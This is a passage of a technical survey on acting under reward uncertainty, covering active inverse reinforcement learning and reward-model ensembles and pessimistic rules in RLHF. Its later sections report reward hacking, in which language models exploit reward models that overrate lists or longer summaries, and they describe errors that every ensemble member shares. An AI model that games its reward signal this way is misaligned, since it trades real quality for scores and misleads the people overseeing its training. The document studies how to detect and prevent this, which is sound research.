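Suppose a robot recognises terrain only by its colour, and the expert often walked on grey gravel. Grey ice looks the same to the robot. After many demonstrations, the posterior reward for grey cells might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the worst 5% of samples average only -0.2. The robot will cross the ice whether it plans with the mean, the MAP reward or the worst sampled reward. A user who chose a cautious planner for protection has the most reason to feel misled, because it gives none here.

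*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows this kind of false certainty in a simulation. The true reward depended on both features and their products. A learner that assumed a linear reward became very certain about the reward but had high regret in new environments. Low uncertainty is therefore no evidence that the learner's set of possible rewards contains the true one.

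### Asking where a mistake would be worst

If the model is sound and the posterior is merely wide, the learner can ask for another demonstration instead of guessing. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the question by its effect on regret. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, repeats four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the optimal policy for the MAP reward.
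2. For each possible starting state, calculate that policy's regret against the optimal policy under every sampled reward.
3. Take a high percentile of these regrets, such as the 95th, and ask the expert what to do in the state where it is highest.
4. Update the posterior, and stop when the highest percentile falls below a chosen limit.

In the three-route example, the MAP policy takes route A and has a regret of 35 with probability 0.1. The 95th percentile of its regret is 35, so the robot asks. If the probability of w = -20 were 0.04, that percentile would be 0 and the robot would set out without asking, even though its expected regret would be 1.4.

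The rule ignores uncertainty that can't change the policy. In one of the paper's grids, every path from the rightmost cells crosses a blue cell. The reward for blue is unknown, but it raises or lowers the return of all those paths together, so learning it wouldn't help the robot choose between them. After one query there, ActiveVaR queries about a yellow cell the robot could avoid. An older method, which queries wherever the expert's action is hardest to predict, queries beside a blue cell again.

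In random grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than this older method or random questions. In a grid with a barrier, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst regret close to zero. Brown, Cui and Niekum also let the robot show a path and ask which parts were good. For these questions, a method that maximises information about the reward learned more from each question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

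They also simulated a robot that learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table. It considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest 95th-percentile error. Choosing questions this way led to smaller errors than asking at random, and the percentile stayed above the largest error the robot made. That is encouraging for the stopping rule, although the demonstrators were simulated.

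### Questions with a guarantee

A state can have high regret because of a mistake that comes later. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other -2. Both lead to the second state, where one action gives 10 and the other -10. The learner is uncertain which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.9, a wrong guess in both states has a regret of 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first.

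If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is 10.5. A reliable answer about the first state would lower this to 9.5, and one about the second would lower it to 1.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues therefore use immediate regret, the loss from one action if the robot acts optimally afterwards. Their rule, PAC-EIG, compares the robot's action in each state with every alternative and labels the action correct, approximately correct or not correct. It then requests a demonstration from the starting state expected to give the most information about these labels. The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning its regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 - δ.

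The proof has three steps. As long as no policy meets the goal, some state must have a noticeable chance of a serious mistake. An expert's action in that state gives at least a minimum amount of information about the mistake. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must eventually reach the goal. With S states and A actions, the expected number of questions is at most

4 log(3) S² A³ (A - 1)⁴ / (δ (1 - exp(-β(1 - γ)ε))²)

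if the learner asks about single actions. This is the first such guarantee for an expert who makes random mistakes, but the bound is far too loose for planning a budget. For 64 states, 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it comes to about 28 billion questions.

In practice, far fewer questions were enough. On 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that weights each state by its occupancy reached zero true regret within 50 questions, while ActiveVaR and a rule that seeks information about the reward itself did worse. When the robot could start anywhere on an 8-by-8 grid, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new rules.

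A robot can learn what to do without resolving all its uncertainty about the reward. If one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the only alternative is worth 1, the robot should take the first action either way. Similarly, the robot with three routes takes route C for any w below -3, so it doesn't need to know whether w is -10 or -100. But that difference would matter in an environment where the only clear route took 50 steps.

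A learner also wastes questions if it mistakes an expert's randomness for its own uncertainty. In one test, a grid contained a "jail" that the agent could never leave, where all actions were equally good. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses at random there, so a learner that picked its questions by looking for unpredictable actions asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful. PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

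### Comparing rewards instead of actions

Active inverse reward design puts the questions to a designer instead of a demonstrator. Mindermann and colleagues offer a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour in a training environment. The algorithm chooses the set with the highest

information = H(answer) - E[ H(answer, given the true reward) ],

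where H is entropy. The second term prevents the problem with the jail. If two rewards lead to identical behaviour, the designer's answer is a coin toss, but it would still be one if the learner knew the true reward, so the question has no value.

Their example is a flight-booking program for a customer called Alice. Alice writes a reward that correctly selects a nonstop flight for $7 but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The best flight in the training set can't reveal this omission. The algorithm therefore offers her two rewards that both ignore stops, one of which selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight Alice wants most, but by choosing the $8 one she shows that avoiding a night flight is worth the extra money to her.

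In simulations, Mindermann and colleagues planned with the posterior mean and measured regret in unseen environments. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the sets by information gain reduced regret further. The learner could also infer a reward with hundreds of feature interactions from questions about simple linear rewards, if its own hypotheses included those interactions.

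Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. Liampas's batches of new environments overcome this limit. When new features appeared in each batch, the robot needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. However, the robot's list of features already included the new ones, with values of zero until they appeared, so it had to learn their weights but didn't have to discover that they existed.

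### What answers cannot repair

A learner uses its current posterior to choose which demonstrations to request, so overconfidence can stop it from requesting the right ones. When Bajgar and colleagues let the learner request up to 30 demonstrations, QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten. ActiveVaR's stopping rule is also vulnerable to overconfidence, because a posterior that is too narrow makes the remaining regret look smaller than it is.

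If the model of the expert is wrong, more answers can make the learner certain of the wrong reward. The learner that assumed β = 5 would still estimate w at -2.4 after a million trips. Most of the experiments on questions can't reveal this problem, because their simulated experts followed the model that the learner assumed. Real people may also be unable to answer, since a driver may have no reliable preference about a situation they have never faced.

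The expert's answers also can't separate two things that look identical to the robot. Suppose half the grey cells are harmless gravel and half are ice with w = -20, and the robot asks about 1,000 of them. If crossing a cell saves two steps and β = 1, the expert crosses 88% of the gravel cells and almost none of the ice cells, or 44% overall. The learner estimates w at about -2.2 for every grey cell, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This estimate is wrong for both materials, and when the robot chooses among the three routes, it leads the robot across a cell that may be ice. An engineer who compared the expert's answers cell by cell could notice that they depended on location, and add a sensor that distinguishes ice from gravel.

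## The same choice in reward models for language models

Developers often train a language model on a reward learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to give preferred answers higher scores, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Developers again have to act on an uncertain reward in cases the human evidence doesn't cover.

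The usual model of a comparison is the formula that Bayesian REX uses for pairs of games, with β = 1. Developers usually fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, then train the language model to maximise

(average reward) - τ × KL(trained model, original model).

The KL term penalises answers that the original model would rarely generate. Best-of-n is a simpler method in which the original model generates n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

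Both methods favour high scores, so they select both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. The overrated answers tend to be unlike any that people compared. As optimisation continues, the score keeps rising, but the answers eventually get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

### What carries over from demonstrations

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the same kind of likelihood applies when a person picks the best of a few answers and when the expert in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks one path from all the possible ones.

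Comparisons therefore leave a similar ambiguity. They depend only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to that prompt does not affect them. Potential shaping reduces to adding this constant, because a complete answer counts as a single action. Changes in transition probabilities are also not a problem here, because each word the model writes is always added to the text.

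Comparisons can supply evidence that demonstrations lack. A person can say which of two terrible answers is worse, but an expert who always takes a detour doesn't show how bad the avoided cell is. However, people can't compare every kind of answer, and optimisation tends to lead to the kinds they missed. There is also no expert whose return could serve as a reference point. Unlike most of the planners in earlier sections, though, language models are usually trained with a KL penalty to keep them near familiar behaviour.

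### Three ways to combine an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points. Each member is a single fit to the comparisons, so the spread of the members' scores is only a rough substitute for a posterior. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this invented example, five members score three answers.

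| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, -1 | 3.0 | -1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.8 from all five | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks A above B, and the other two rules rank B above A. When all three answers are available, each rule selects a different one. A is a good choice if the -1 is mistaken, but a bad one if the four high scores are mistaken. The variance penalty selects B even though every member scores C higher than B, because it counts C's 6 as risk, as Liampas's penalty did.

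Added constants can change which response the minimum selects, the same problem that affected worst-case planners. If the fifth member added 5 to all its scores for this prompt, it would fit the comparisons equally well, but the minimum would now select A. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each compared pair close to zero.

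In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from the entropic risk measure, which Javed and colleagues tried as a smooth alternative to CVaR. With κ = 1/τ, a very large τ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores have a normal distribution, the measure equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance rule. At τ = 1, the entropic measure gives 0.6 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.2 for C, so it selects C. The variance rule gives C 1.5, which is below every member's score, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of the distribution.

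Hahami and colleagues also propose using the weight of the KL penalty as τ, which would leave one fewer setting to tune. At the weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, this would subtract 50 times the variance, whereas the best multiple in their best-of-n tests was 0.5. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments showing that the larger penalty would work.

### Why pessimism can succeed

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could measure the true quality of every answer. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on preference labels from the larger model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

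With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell when the ensemble averaged its rewards, but not when it used the more cautious rules, the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered performance.

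Zhu and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason for pessimism. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ. Maximum likelihood then estimates the weights well in the directions along which the compared answers differed. But a policy that maximises the estimated reward can do badly if even one answer is overrated. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which this policy's reward is on average at least 0.1 below that of the best answer, for any number of comparisons above one.

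Their pessimistic method uses the lowest reward within a confidence region around the estimate. For a single prompt, the reward of an answer becomes

θ̂ · (φ - v) - f √( (φ - v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ - v) ).

Here θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights, v is a reference vector, and f is the radius of the region, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each feature, so the penalty is large for features that rarely differed.

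The method's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the comparisons vary in the features that distinguish the best answer from v. They don't have to cover bad answers, because a poorly covered answer gets a large penalty.

The choice of v matters for the same reason that the choice of reference point matters in worst-case planning. Suppose two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so with v = (0, 0) the penalty on either answer can be arbitrarily large. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the penalty stays finite. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common features in the data, which is similar to using the training feature counts that worked best in Lavaland.

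### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles than Coste and colleagues did. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers but disagreed on optimised ones, especially if their pretraining seeds differed.

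Averaging reward models helped more when the models were pretrained separately. In a summarisation task, best-of-n with the mean of five such models produced summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

However, all the members of the ensemble rewarded some of the same habits. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in one set of human comparisons, but roughly 50% of the model's answers after reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean reward. In another task, the summaries doubled in length. Using the ensemble's minimum reward can't correct such an error, because no member gives these answers a low score.

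Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can reveal. Suppose J members have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J - 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 - ρ)(J - 1)/J.

With five members and σ = 1, a correlation of 0.5 gives an error variance of 0.6 and a disagreement of 0.4. Raising the correlation to 0.9 increases the error variance to 0.92 but lowers the disagreement to 0.08, so the ensemble looks more certain even though it is less accurate.

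They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, because the members would give the same scores if the answer really were that good. Adding members doesn't help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a growing ensemble leads to the policy that maximizes the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

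An answer can be suspicious even if every reward model gives it the same score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtracts its prediction error from the reward. The error is larger on unusual answers, so this penalty could lower the reward for some answers that every member of an ensemble overrates.

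They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to n = 512 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
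| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The network had learned only from GSM8K questions. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model gave the best results, so the penalty succeeded there partly because the reward model failed so badly.

The tests also favour a rule that ranks familiar answers higher, because a correct answer must follow a set format. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the format fell from 1st to 996th out of 1,000. An excellent but unusual answer might fall just as far, much as the cautious measure in Breakout rejected the best player.

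### Posteriors over a language model's reward

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed language model. The Bayesian layer uses the Laplace approximation, so its mean and MAP rewards are identical, and its uncertainty has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' penalty. The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. Model size and the starting model mattered more than the method. The study measured accuracy and calibration on comparisons and didn't train any language model on the rewards, so it can't show which estimate best prevents reward hacking.

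*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates an interval around each score and, during training, adjusts each answer's influence on the language model according to how uncertain its score is. In experiments on three preference datasets, this led to less reward hacking than standard training.

Other methods train the language model on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained model implies a reward, which is higher for answers that training has made more probable. The pessimistic method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* trains several such models and uses the minimum of their implied rewards.

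Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can also treat a finished language model as the expert. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over the reward that would explain the model's answers relative to a baseline model's. An auditor can tell from a wide posterior that many different goals fit the same behaviour. The auditor then checks whether the uncertainty is trustworthy and whether the inferred reward is useful for training.

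*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses AVRIL to align large language models, and *X-KD* (2026) uses it to train one language model to learn from another. AVRIL was overconfident in Bajgar and colleagues' grids, so a developer who wanted to penalise uncertain answers would need to check its intervals first.

### How much optimisation

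The case against pessimism is strongest when the KL penalty is large. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has weight τ, the best policy can't change the original model's probability of any answer by more than a factor of exp(1/τ). When τ is large, the policy therefore stays close to the original model, and the maximum-likelihood reward is good enough if the comparisons cover the answers that model would write. Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has no KL penalty, so it doesn't contradict this result.

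This guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.2 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 15,000. The experiments used τ = 1 and compared the method with optimistic alternatives, not pessimistic ones.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) recommends dropping the other safeguard, the KL penalty. In its experiments, the penalty was unnecessary once the reward model itself was pessimistic, and it excluded good policies that were far from the original model.

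KL divergence also gives a common scale for comparing the best-of-n experiments. Best-of-n changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most log n - (n - 1)/n, which is 2.5 for 32 answers, 3.2 for 64, 5.2 for 512 and 8.4 for 12,500.

At the low end of this scale, the choice of rule makes little difference. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Only 44 problems had any correct answers to choose from. The minimum and the disagreement penalty each led to a correct choice on 13 of these problems, the mean on 12, and the best single reward model on 9. With so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest advantage for any rule. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used up to 64 answers, also found small differences. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although cautious rules did slightly better with small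 reward models on one task.

The evidence for pessimism comes from heavier optimisation. In Coste and colleagues' tests with 12,500 answers and noisy labels, their two cautious rules outperformed the mean. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n, and the same rules also outperformed the mean there when no KL penalty was used. Yu and colleagues' results at 512 answers also favour a pessimistic penalty, but they compared it with a single reward model, not with the mean of an ensemble.

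Developers have increasingly moved to verifiable rewards for very long training, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Answers in clinical counselling and creative writing are harder to verify. In both areas, Baldo and colleagues found that when they trained on a reward model alone, the reward model's scores kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. They had another language model read the answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. The penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results.

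The mean is therefore a reasonable default for best-of-n with a few dozen answers, or for training with a strong KL penalty. With thousands of answers or a weak KL penalty, the evidence favours a pessimistic rule, as long as the reward models disagree about the answers they overrate. If they all overrate the same answers, the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble.
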